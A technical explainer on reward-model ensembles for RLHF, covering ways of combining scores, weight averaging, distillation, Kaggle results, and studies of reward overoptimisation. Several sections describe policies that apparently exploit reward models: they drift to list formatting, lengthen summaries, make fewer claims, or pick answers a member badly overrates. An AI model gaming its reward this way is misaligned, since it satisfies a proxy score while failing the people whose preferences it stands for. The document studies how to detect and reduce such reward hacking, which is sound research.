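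The mean favors B because member 5 scores it so highly. A developer may want that if member 5's score reflects something real that the other scores miss. But letting one high score decide is a serious risk during best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, where the policy produces many answers and the one that some member badly overrates tends to win.

The median, or middle value, is unaffected by how extreme member 5's prediction is, and it selects C. It works well as long as only a minority of the members are wrong about an answer.

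The minimum counts only the lowest score. It rejects B, which four members score as mediocre, but it also rejects C, which four members rank first. The minimum also tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation lets the developer choose how cautious to be:

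$$s_{\text{combined}} = \bar{s} - k \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from member $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the mean and $k$ sets the penalty. In the example, B wins if $k$ is below 0.24, C wins between 0.24 and 0.73, and A wins above that. The right value of $k$ depends on how well disagreement among members predicts error, so the developer has to find it by experiment.

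In practice the choice may matter less than this example suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues compared all four rules in best-of-n sampling with five-member ensembles and found small differences, with the mean usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better when smaller reward models scored summaries, but the mean is a reasonable default. None of the rules corrects an error that all members share. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the mean, median and minimum all rise by two points and the standard deviation stays the same.

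The cautious rules are also unsuitable for predicting votes, which requires a probability. Lowering both answers' scores because the members are unsure about them has no clear meaning for the chance that one beats the other. The developer can instead average either the members' margins or their probabilities. If two members have margins of 4 and 0, the average margin of 2 gives a probability of 88%, while averaging their probabilities of 98% and 50% gives 74%. Averaging probabilities is more cautious when members disagree, and the developer can test which method works better on votes outside the training and test sets.

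### Averaging the weights instead of the predictions

Ramé and colleagues avoid the cost of running every member by averaging the members' weights. If member $i$ has weights $\phi_i$, the combined model has the weights

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

where $M$ is the number of members. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than one member.

It is surprising that averaging weights works, because networks trained from scratch can easily end up with their units arranged differently. Suppose one network detects rhyme in its first unit and jokes in its second, and another does the reverse. Both work well, but averaging their weights gives a network with two units that each respond to a mixture of rhyme and jokes. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained network only a little, so members that start from the same pretrained network mostly keep the same arrangement.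 Ramé and colleagues found that mixing the weights of two such reward models gives a model whose accuracy is at least the average of their accuracies, taken in the same proportions.

Starting the score layer from random weights could spoil this, because poor early updates would distort the network beneath it. Ramé and colleagues therefore first trained the score layer with the rest of the network frozen. They started every member from the result, then trained each one with its own settings and order of votes.

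One paper tested averaging ensemble members' weights on summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from a large language model in place of human votes. On 92,000 pairs of summaries written by newer models, averaging two members' weights was about as accurate as averaging their predictions, and sometimes slightly more so. The paper also reports that the weight average is less affected by wrong labels, which individual members tend to memorise.

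As a toy example of how that could happen, suppose one of five members has memorised a wrong label through two weights in consecutive layers. Both weights are 1 in that member and 0 in the others, and the memorised effect depends on their product. Averaging the five predictions leaves a fifth of the effect. Averaging the weights instead makes each one 0.2, so their product is 0.04 and a twenty-fifth of the effect remains. A useful pattern that all five members share keeps its full strength either way.

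The gains carried over to training a policy. The policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same kind of AI labeller that had supplied the training labels, so this result is only weak evidence that people would agree. As training continued, the score from a separate control model eventually fell, but averaging more members delayed the fall.

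Weight averaging only works for members with the same architecture and pretraining, so it can't combine different model families. With LoRA, a developer should average the full corrections $BA$, because averaging $B$ and $A$ separately can give the wrong correction. For example, if one adapter has $B = A = 1$ and another has $B = A = -1$, both make a correction of 1, but averaging the parts separately gives $B = A = 0$ and therefore no correction. The averaged model gives only one score per answer, so a developer who wants to measure disagreement has to keep the original members.

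### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model or an ensemble, the teacher, predicts for each outcome. The usual loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher predicts 55% for A, 25% for B and 20% for a tie, and the student predicts 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is about 0.06.

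A teacher's probabilities can be more useful than votes for training a student. A single vote for A does not show whether 55% or 95% of people would choose A, while the teacher estimates that share using what it learned from similar pairs. The teacher can also label pairs that nobody has voted on, so the student can train on far more data. Since the student trains only on the text and the probabilities, the teachers can come from any mixture of model families.

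The student learns the errors that the teacher's members share. It also learns to be overconfident if the teacher has memorised the votes on the pairs it labels. The five-fold arrangement described above avoids this overconfidence, because each pair can get its probabilities from a teacher that did not train on it. Like weight averaging, distillation normally discards the disagreement among the members. Every member still has to be trained, so distillation makes most sense for a model that will score a very large number of answers or has to run on limited hardware.

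### What happened on real votes

The 2024 Kaggle competition tested these methods on votes from Arena. LMSYS gave competitors about 55,000 training conversations and kept 25,000 more hidden for the test. Prizes totaled $100,000. The score was the log loss over three outcomes (a win by A, a win by B or a tie), so predicting a probability of one third for each outcome scores 1.10.

Golubev, whose own team came 33rd, reports in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* that the winning team used distillation. The winners trained very large models, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, in five folds. For each fold, they distilled the large model's predictions into a copy of Gemma 2 9B using the KL loss. They then averaged the LoRA layers of the five copies to get one model. The work took a cluster of eight A100 graphics cards. Zhou, a member of the winning team, describes the result in the model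 card as a single Gemma classifier that reads the question and both answers and outputs the three probabilities.

A team could rank highly without an ensemble. The fourth-place entry, out of 1,849 teams, used a single Gemma 2 9B classifier. Li explains in *LMSYS* that the team first trained a model on the official votes and 33,000 additional ones. In a form of distillation with one teacher, this model then labelled 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the team trained a new model from scratch on the combined set of more than 100,000 pairs. For each test pair, the team averaged the final model's predictions for the two possible answer orders.

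Li's team also corrected some predictions by hand. If one answer was empty, they gave the other an 88% chance of winning, and if the answers were identical, they gave a tie an 88% chance. They did not go higher because votes are noisy and log loss rises steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. A vote for the empty answer gives a log loss of 3.2 at the 4% probability they assigned it, compared with 5.3 at 0.5%.

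Several other teams combined model families. rbiswasfc, a member of the third-place team, trained Llama and Gemma models for the team's entry, in runs of about 12 and 20 hours. *This Repo is for Kaggle* combined Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B in one of its submissions. It also divided the models' outputs by 1.03 before turning them into probabilities, a slight correction for overconfidence.

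It is unclear from the rankings how much ensembling gained over the best single model. The winners' method combined distillation, averaging over folds, and teachers nearly eight times larger than the final model, and Golubev does not separate the effects of the three. Small differences in rank are also weak evidence, because the final standings went through what Golubev calls a "significant shake-up".

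A rough calculation suggests that the gain from averaging alone is small. If a model's margin is wrong by $\delta$, the log loss rises by about $p(1-p)\delta^2/2$, where $p$ is the true probability. If $p$ is 70% and a typical error is 0.5, the error adds about 0.026 to a single model's log loss. Averaging five members would remove about 0.004 of that if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, and about 0.017 if the correlation were 0.2. Most of the log loss comes from the unpredictability of the votes, which no ensemble can remove. Improvements of this size can decide a competition, but they would hardly matter to someone who only wants to know which answer people are likely to prefer.

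*LoRA-LiteE* (Yang, Tao and Fan, 2024) reports a far larger gain on the competition's data, but the result is not convincing. Its ensemble averaged the predictions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The log loss fell to 0.99, from 1.27 for Gemma and 1.35 for Llama. Both single models did worse than a constant guess of one third for each outcome, which suggests severe overconfidence. Averaging probabilities reduces overconfidence almost automatically, so better calibration of either model might have achieved much of the same gain. The reported accuracies of 72% and 75% for the single models also look implausibly high for votes that include ties.

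A multilingual successor with a $50,000 prize fund ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Its organisers, WSDM (a conference on web search and data mining), Kaggle and LMSYS, asked for models that were efficient as well as accurate. This favours weight averaging and distillation over a large ensemble whose models must all run for every prediction.

Later work on Arena votes suggests another source of diversity. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) predicts which of two language models will win on a given prompt, using only the prompt and the models' identities. On 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 models, it predicted votes much better than the models' average rankings did, and it improved with more training data. Because it doesn't see the answers, it can't be misled by the length or formatting of a particular answer, so its errors should be less correlated with those of an ordinary preference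 model. It could be a useful addition to an ensemble when the developer knows which models wrote the answers, but it would not help with best-of-n sampling, where all the answers come from the same model.

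## What happens when a policy is optimised against an ensemble

Held-out votes show how well a preference model scores typical answers. Optimising a policy against the model favours the answers it scores highest, which are likely to include any that it badly overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores nearly everything sensibly but overrates one answer in 1,000 by ten points. Only about one held-out pair in 500 contains such an answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the flaw. But if a policy generates 1,000 answers to a prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and that answer will almost certainly get the top score. With 12,500 answers, at least one is practically certain to be overrated.

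Suppose five reward models have this flaw, but each overrates different answers. Their mean score overrates five answers in 1,000 by two points each, so the mistakes are more common but much smaller. Taking the minimum score avoids these mistakes, because whenever one model overrates an answer, the other four don't. But if all five overrate the same answers, every rule for combining their scores will pick those answers.

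Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to whether optimising against a reward model will lead to overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The model with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not lead to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did.

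### A limit on what search can exploit

How much an ensemble helps depends on how hard the policy searches and how similar the members' errors are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a formula that combines the two. Suppose an ensemble's mean score picks the best of $K$ answers, and let $v$ be the variance of the averaged error. Leaving aside any constant that applies to every answer to the prompt, the winning score exceeds the answer's true quality, on average, by at most

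$$\sqrt{2 v \log K}$$

The formula holds if large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$. Adding members to the ensemble lowers $v$, and searching through more answers raises $K$. With five members, the averaging formula from the previous section gives a $v$ of 0.84 times a single model's error variance if the correlation between members' errors is 0.8, and 0.36 times if it is 0.2.

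The limit depends heavily on the correlation between members. At a correlation of 0.2, five members choosing among 12,500 answers have the same limit as a single model choosing among 30. At 0.8, they have the same limit as a single model choosing among about 2,800.

The condition about large errors matters because rare mistakes contribute little to the variance. An error of ten points on one answer in 1,000 has a variance of only 0.1. Putting that into the formula with $K = 1{,}000$ would give a limit of about 1.2 points, even though the search finds a ten-point error 63% of the time. A developer therefore can't measure the variance on ordinary answers and assume that the limit will hold.

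### Five seeds and artificial labels

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large reward model. It had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public project that simulates human feedback. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the reward model labelled the better one. The researchers also made a second version of the data, in which they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

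All five reward models learned from the same labels. The main results are for members with 44 million parameters, which is tiny for a reward model. Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics card for 1,000 prompts. With correct labels, the ensembles' final true scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. Using the minimum or the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case. Using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when labels were flipped, because a large enough error in one member can still raise the average.

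Win rates are easier to interpret than these percentages, because a score has no natural zero. With false labels and n = 12,500, the large model scored the ensembles' choices higher than the single models' choices about 58% of the time. The three rules' win rates were within half a percentage point of each other, so the mean's lower average score may come from a small number of very bad choices. Ensembles of larger reward models, with 1.3 billion parameters each, had higher win rates against single models, at 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

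Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, using reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse. With the smaller penalty, the ensembles remained stable even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

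How much the members disagreed during training helps to explain why the penalty worked. When the policy trained against the mean with false labels, the variance between members increased about 2.5-fold, as the policy moved towards answers that some members overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. Four members worked noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little.

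The policies' answers show both the benefit and its limits. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model named the right airport and then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter answer without the repetition, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

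### Human votes and different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on three tasks. Two used human votes, on summaries of Reddit posts and on answers from a helpful assistant. The third task was to write summaries factually consistent with a source text, and its reward models learned from judgements of single statements instead of votes.

Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models for each task and size came from five pretraining runs and were about equally accurate on held-out data. To see whether the models still agreed after optimisation, the researchers had one model pick the best of n answers and the others score its choice. The model that made the choice gave it the highest score. Models from the same pretraining run scored it lower, and models from other runs scored it lower still. Using larger reward models did not close this gap.

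As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's new answers became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was lowest between models from different pretraining runs. A second reward model is therefore a better check on a policy's progress if it comes from a different pretraining run, because a model from the same run is likely to overrate the same answers.

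For best-of-n sampling on summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models, each with 3 billion parameters, using the mean. The win rates are against the policy's ordinary summaries:

| What picked the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

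Changing only the fine-tuning seeds removed about one in seven of the single model's losses. Changing the pretraining seeds removed about one in three.

The judge for these figures was a larger reward model trained on the same votes, so it may share some of the ensemble members' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not been trained on the votes. The ensembles again beat single models on both tasks with human votes. On the summaries, pretraining-seed ensembles were significantly better than the rest, but on the assistant task the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

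In reinforcement learning, the first judge's scores sometimes fell even as the policy's objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining-seed ensembles, where it occurred only with the smallest members. PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's scores did, so a judge trained on the same votes as the reward models can make an ensemble look more resistant to overoptimisation than it is.

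### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the specific habits picked up by policies trained against a pretraining-seed ensemble with those picked up by policies trained against a single member of it. They found several habits that the ensemble did not prevent.

On the assistant task, the policy began to write its answers as lists. About 8% of the answers in the vote data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the answers from policies optimised against the ensemble or against three of its members individually. On the Reddit task, the policy optimised against the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. When the aim was factual consistency, summaries got shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be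 wrong.

The list format was about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A developer who checked whether lists tended to win, as one would check for length, would therefore have found nothing unusual. The votes did show a slight preference for longer summaries, which training greatly exaggerated.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves far from the training data, to answers where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions and still be too confident about unfamiliar answers. On the factual task, the policy could also raise every member's score by writing less. Ensembles helped little there, and using members from different pretraining runs made little difference.

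### Why the two experiments led to different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. The most important difference between the two studies is probably the source of the labels.

Coste and colleagues added mistakes by flipping labels at random. Ensemble members are less likely to learn the same wrong rule from these mistakes than from human ones, which often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers.

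The model that produced the labels in the first experiment was also the judge. If that model scored long answers higher than people would, a policy would have appeared to improve by writing longer answers. The experiment could show when the small reward models diverged from the large one, but it could not check the large one against human judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues used a second judge and measured features such as length directly, so they could find problems that a single score would not reveal.

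Coste and colleagues tracked the score and the KL divergence during a reinforcement learning run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the starting policy. Stopping there can therefore understate how much a policy will exploit the reward.

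In best-of-n sampling, though, Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 answers, a KL divergence of 8.4, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64, or about 3.2. This may be one reason why the mean failed in Coste's experiment, with its tiny models and false labels, but was usually the best method or close to it in Eisenstein's.

The two experiments are compatible on the central point. Ensembles did well against errors that varied from member to member, and most errors in the first experiment were of that kind. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues are the better guide for a developer working with human votes.

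### What adding more members can achieve

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that establishes, under certain assumptions, whether a very large ensemble would solve the problem.

Think of each member as the result of repeating the same training recipe with a new seed. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the members' scoring functions, let $R_n$ be their mean, and let $\bar r$ be the mean that infinitely many repetitions would give. For any scoring function $r$, let $Q(r)$ be the average true quality of the answers from the best possible policy for $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The theorem states that $Q(R_n)$ approaches $Q(\bar r)$, with an average gap of at most

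$$\frac{C \, \sigma_{\text{true}} \, \sigma_{\text{member}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of true quality among the starting policy's answers, $\sigma_{\text{member}}$ is the typical distance between one member's scores and $\bar r$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $\beta$. To halve this limit on the gap, a developer needs four times as many members.

The proof has four steps:

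1. The best policy for $r$ multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The gain in true quality is therefore the covariance between true quality and these weights, measured on the starting policy's answers.
2. The difference in quality between the best policies for two scoring functions is the covariance between true quality and the difference in weights. This is at most $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ times the typical size of the difference in weights.
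3. The weights for two scoring functions differ by at most $C$ times the typical distance between the functions themselves.
4. The mean of $n$ independent members is typically within $\sigma_{\text{member}}/\sqrt{n}$ of $\bar r$.

The policy therefore approaches the one that is best for $\bar r$, which may not be best for true quality. A large ensemble removes the whole problem only if $\bar r$ equals true quality, meaning that the members' errors average out to zero on every answer. If the recipe always produces reward models that overrate lists, $\bar r$ overrates lists too, and adding members trained with new seeds will not fix this.

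A small shared error can cause the behaviour that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Suppose 8% of a policy's answers are lists, and that lists are neither better nor worse than other answers. To raise their share to 50%, optimisation has to multiply their odds by 11.5, which takes a shared bonus of $2.44\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the bonus is only 0.24 points. A reward model with that bonus would predict that lists win 56% of otherwise even comparisons, which would barely affect its accuracy on votes.

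The theorem also helps explain why varying the pretraining seed worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed. If all members start from the same pretrained network, errors specific to that network are part of $\bar r$. If the recipe includes pretraining, many of those errors average out. Errors that come from the votes remain in both cases.

The result assumes that the members are independent draws from the same recipe, that their scores have fixed upper and lower limits, that the scores are combined by taking the mean, and that the policy is exactly optimal for its objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did no experiments with ensembles, but they did test training methods on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n sampling came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while PPO and two other common training methods fell well short. The assumption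 of an optimal policy is therefore more realistic for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning.

The constant can also be enormous. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case value of $C$ is $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion when $\beta = 0.1$. The real gap may be far smaller, but with a weak KL penalty a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many members would be enough. The theorem does show that a weak penalty can let small errors in the reward do a lot of damage, which is consistent with what Coste and colleagues found when they removed the penalty.

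### Penalising uncertainty without an ensemble

During reinforcement learning, every member of the ensemble has to score every new answer, so several groups have looked for ways to get a similar penalty with less computation. One way is to use smaller members. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads on one network. This fits the ranking in the previous section, in which adapters could differ more than heads.

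Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use only one reward model. They take the vector $e$ that its last layer produces for an answer and measure how well the training data covers that kind of vector:

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum runs over all the answers in the training votes, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale.

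For example, suppose 100 training answers have the vector (1, 0), four have (0, 1), and $\lambda = 1$. Then $M$ has 101 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $b = 1$, a new answer with the vector (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/101} \approx 0.10$, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/5} \approx 0.45$. The program can compute the inverse of $M$ before training the policy, so each new answer requires very little extra computation.

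An ensemble penalty lowers the score of each answer separately. AdvPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, instead starts with all the score-layer weights that are reasonably consistent with the votes. It finds the weights that give the policy's answers the lowest average score relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, and trains the policy against those weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each answer for its own worst case. They also report that AdvPO reduced overoptimisation on assistant and summarisation tasks, based on evaluations that included human judges.

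The theory behind the measure assumes an infinitely wide network, and the measure covers only uncertainty about the final layer. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that methods like this one leave out uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining. If the network represents a careful answer and a careless one with the same vector, both get the same score and the same uncertainty.

Unlike an ensemble's variance, the measure grows reliably as vectors move further into directions that the training data covers poorly. That should help with unfamiliar answers. It would probably not have stopped the drift towards lists, because lists were already familiar, making up about 8% of the training answers, and the problem was that they scored too high.

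Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose an even simpler method, SignCert-PO, which doesn't need the training votes. It builds on a training algorithm that writes several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The difference between an answer's score and this average is called its advantage, $A$. If a small change to the score layer would turn a positive advantage into a negative one, the policy should not rely on it. The smallest change that could do so is

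$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|}$$

where $h$ is the answer's vector and $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious it is.

For example, suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but one has a vector at distance 1 from the group's average vector and the other at distance 5. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, the method multiplies the first advantage by 0.6 and the second by −1. The policy learns to write the ordinary answer more often and to avoid the unusual one, even though their scores are equal.

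### How the older findings hold up

Ono and colleagues also tested an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement, and got worse results than the work of Coste and colleagues would suggest. They trained policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. As in the older experiment, one larger model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against reference answers.

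| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Single reward model | Ensemble of three | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
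| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Policies trained against the ensemble did worse than those trained against the single reward model in all four summarisation settings, and the smallest policy did worse than with no reinforcement learning. The ensemble gave better results in both instruction settings, but only because training against the single model made the policies worse, while training against the ensemble left them about as good as they were at the start.

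Ono and colleagues deliberately made the comparison strict by giving the ensemble smaller members, so that three of them together were about as large as the single model or somewhat larger. This is a fair test for a developer with limited memory, but the older experiments compared an ensemble with one of its own members. Member size doesn't explain the worst result, because the smallest policy had almost the same win rate, 5.9%, when it was given an ensemble of three full-sized members.

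The arbitrary constants in the members' scores may be part of the explanation. Ono and colleagues describe training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which does not determine these constants, and then subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, which the constants can inflate. But Coste and colleagues also used the ordinary loss and got good results, so the constants are unlikely to be the only cause. Using three members instead of five may also have hurt the results.

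The exact figures call for some caution. Most of the ensemble results outside the two smallest summarisation settings come from a single run. SignCert-PO is the researchers' own method, and they tuned every method using the same judge and prompts as the final evaluation. They also had to write their own version of AdvPO, which beat the single reward model in five of the six settings, though in one of them by only 0.1 points. It took about 50% longer per training step, while the ensemble of small members took no extra time.

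Two other judges provided a check on the results for the smallest policy. One of them, Gemma 3, came from a different model family and had not produced the training labels. Under Gemma 3, the ensemble's win rate was 3.5% and the single reward model's was 13.3%, so the ensemble's poor result for this policy was not an artefact of the main judge.

The single model's result also depends heavily on when training stops. With the smallest policy, its win rate reached about 56% during training, then fell to 21%. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more than the ensemble did, but a developer needs a trustworthy judge to know when to stop.

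For best-of-n sampling, the newer evidence is more favourable to ensembles. Afrin and Shihab had five existing reward models choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where they could check correctness exactly. They tested every subset of the five, so the comparison didn't depend on which models were in a small ensemble. The full ensemble's choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model's (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overestimated the quality of the chosen answers much less.

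No combination rule clearly beat the mean. A correct answer was available for 44 of the 120 test problems. Of those 44, the mean picked a correct answer for 12, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each for 13, and the model that had looked best in advance for 9. The policy that wrote the answers had 360 million parameters and solved about 3% of the problems on a single try, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

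In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four reward models reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the members' errors. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

The newer results therefore support the claim that ensembles improve best-of-n sampling, though usually only modestly. They contradict Coste and colleagues' finding that cautious ensembles always match or beat a single reward model in reinforcement learning. A KL penalty is still needed. With the smallest policy and a penalty of only 0.001, Ono and colleagues saw true quality collapse both with a single reward model and with SignCert-PO.

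These experiments don't show what happens with much larger models. Ono and colleagues also trained a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, but did not test an ensemble on it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models continued to diverge on optimised answers as their size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, so size alone probably doesn't remove the problem. A developer with enough memory for either three small reward models or one large one should try the large one first, and add a second model from another family if there is room.

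## Whether disagreement among members reveals wrong predictions

A penalty for disagreement only helps if the members of an ensemble disagree more where they are wrong. Suppose three ensembles of five members each predict the probability that a voter will prefer answer A to answer B:

| Ensemble | Members' predictions | Average | Variance from the votes | Variance from disagreement | Total variance |
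|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Scattered | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Confident | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The table splits the variance as in the first section. If a member predicts $p$, the vote has a variance of $p(1-p)$ under that prediction. For the scattered ensemble this gives 0.09, 0.21, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, with an average of 0.17. The members' predictions differ from their average by 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average squared difference is 0.08. These two parts of the variance add up to 0.25.

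*RewardUQ* also gives a version of this split that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, instead of variance. The scattered ensemble's total is then 1 bit, with 0.74 from the votes and 0.26 from disagreement. Disagreement makes up 32% of the total with variance and 26% with entropy, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

Suppose that only 30% of voters prefer A in the confident ensemble's pair. Every member is then wrong by 65 percentage points, yet disagreement is zero and the total variance is the lowest in the table. A developer who checked only disputed predictions would never look at this one. Exposing the mistake would take several votes on the same pair, because one vote in 20 should go to B even if the prediction is right.

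An ensemble's average can be right even when its members disagree. If voters are evenly split, an average prediction of 50% is exactly right, even if four of the five members are wrong. Members can also agree on a wrong prediction, so relying on disagreement to find errors can both raise false alarms and miss real errors. Only experiments can show how often each happens.

### How to test the signal

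One test is the rank correlation between disagreement and error. The developer sorts the pairs by disagreement, sorts them again by the size of the error, and measures how similar the two orders are. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Measuring the error requires knowing what share of voters prefer each answer, so this test needs several votes per pair or a simulated voter with known probabilities.

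If there is only one vote or label per pair, the developer can still count each prediction as right or wrong, then use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well disagreement separates the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every wrong prediction has more disagreement than every right one. Suppose four right predictions have disagreements of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10, and two wrong ones have 0.03 and 0.12. The wrong prediction has more disagreement in five of the eight comparisons, so the AUC is about 0.63.

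The most practical test is to drop the most disputed pairs and see how much accuracy improves. In the same example, accuracy is 67% on all six pairs and 75% after dropping the two most disputed. The developer should report how many pairs remain, since almost any useful signal can produce high accuracy if few enough pairs are kept.

### The margin of a single model

A good result on these tests doesn't justify an ensemble, because a single model's margin also predicts errors. A well-calibrated model is wrong about 45% of the time when it predicts 55%, and about 5% of the time when it predicts 95%. If half of its predictions are at 55% and half at 95%, its accuracy is 75%, and dropping the pairs with small margins raises accuracy on the rest to 95%. An ensemble has to identify errors better than a single model's margin does to be worth the extra computation.

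Members' disagreement about probabilities can also simply reflect how close their average margin is to 0. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same spread in margins produces a much larger spread in probabilities near 50%. If the members' margins have a standard deviation of 0.5, their probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.125 when the average margin is 0, but only about 0.023 when it is 3. The variance is about 30 times as large in the first case. Because predictions near 50% are also wrong more often, disagreement would seem to predict errors very well, even if the members disagreed equally about every margin.

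To avoid this, a developer can measure the spread of the margins instead of the probabilities, and compare pairs with similar average margins. If predictions are wrong more often for the more disputed pairs in each group, disagreement adds information that the average margin doesn't contain. The ensemble's average margin is also worth testing, because an ensemble may provide a better margin even if its disagreement is useless.

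A similar problem appears in world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found that disagreement and error both grew as an ensemble predicted further ahead. When the study pooled predictions from all time steps, the number of steps ahead ranked their errors as well as disagreement did.

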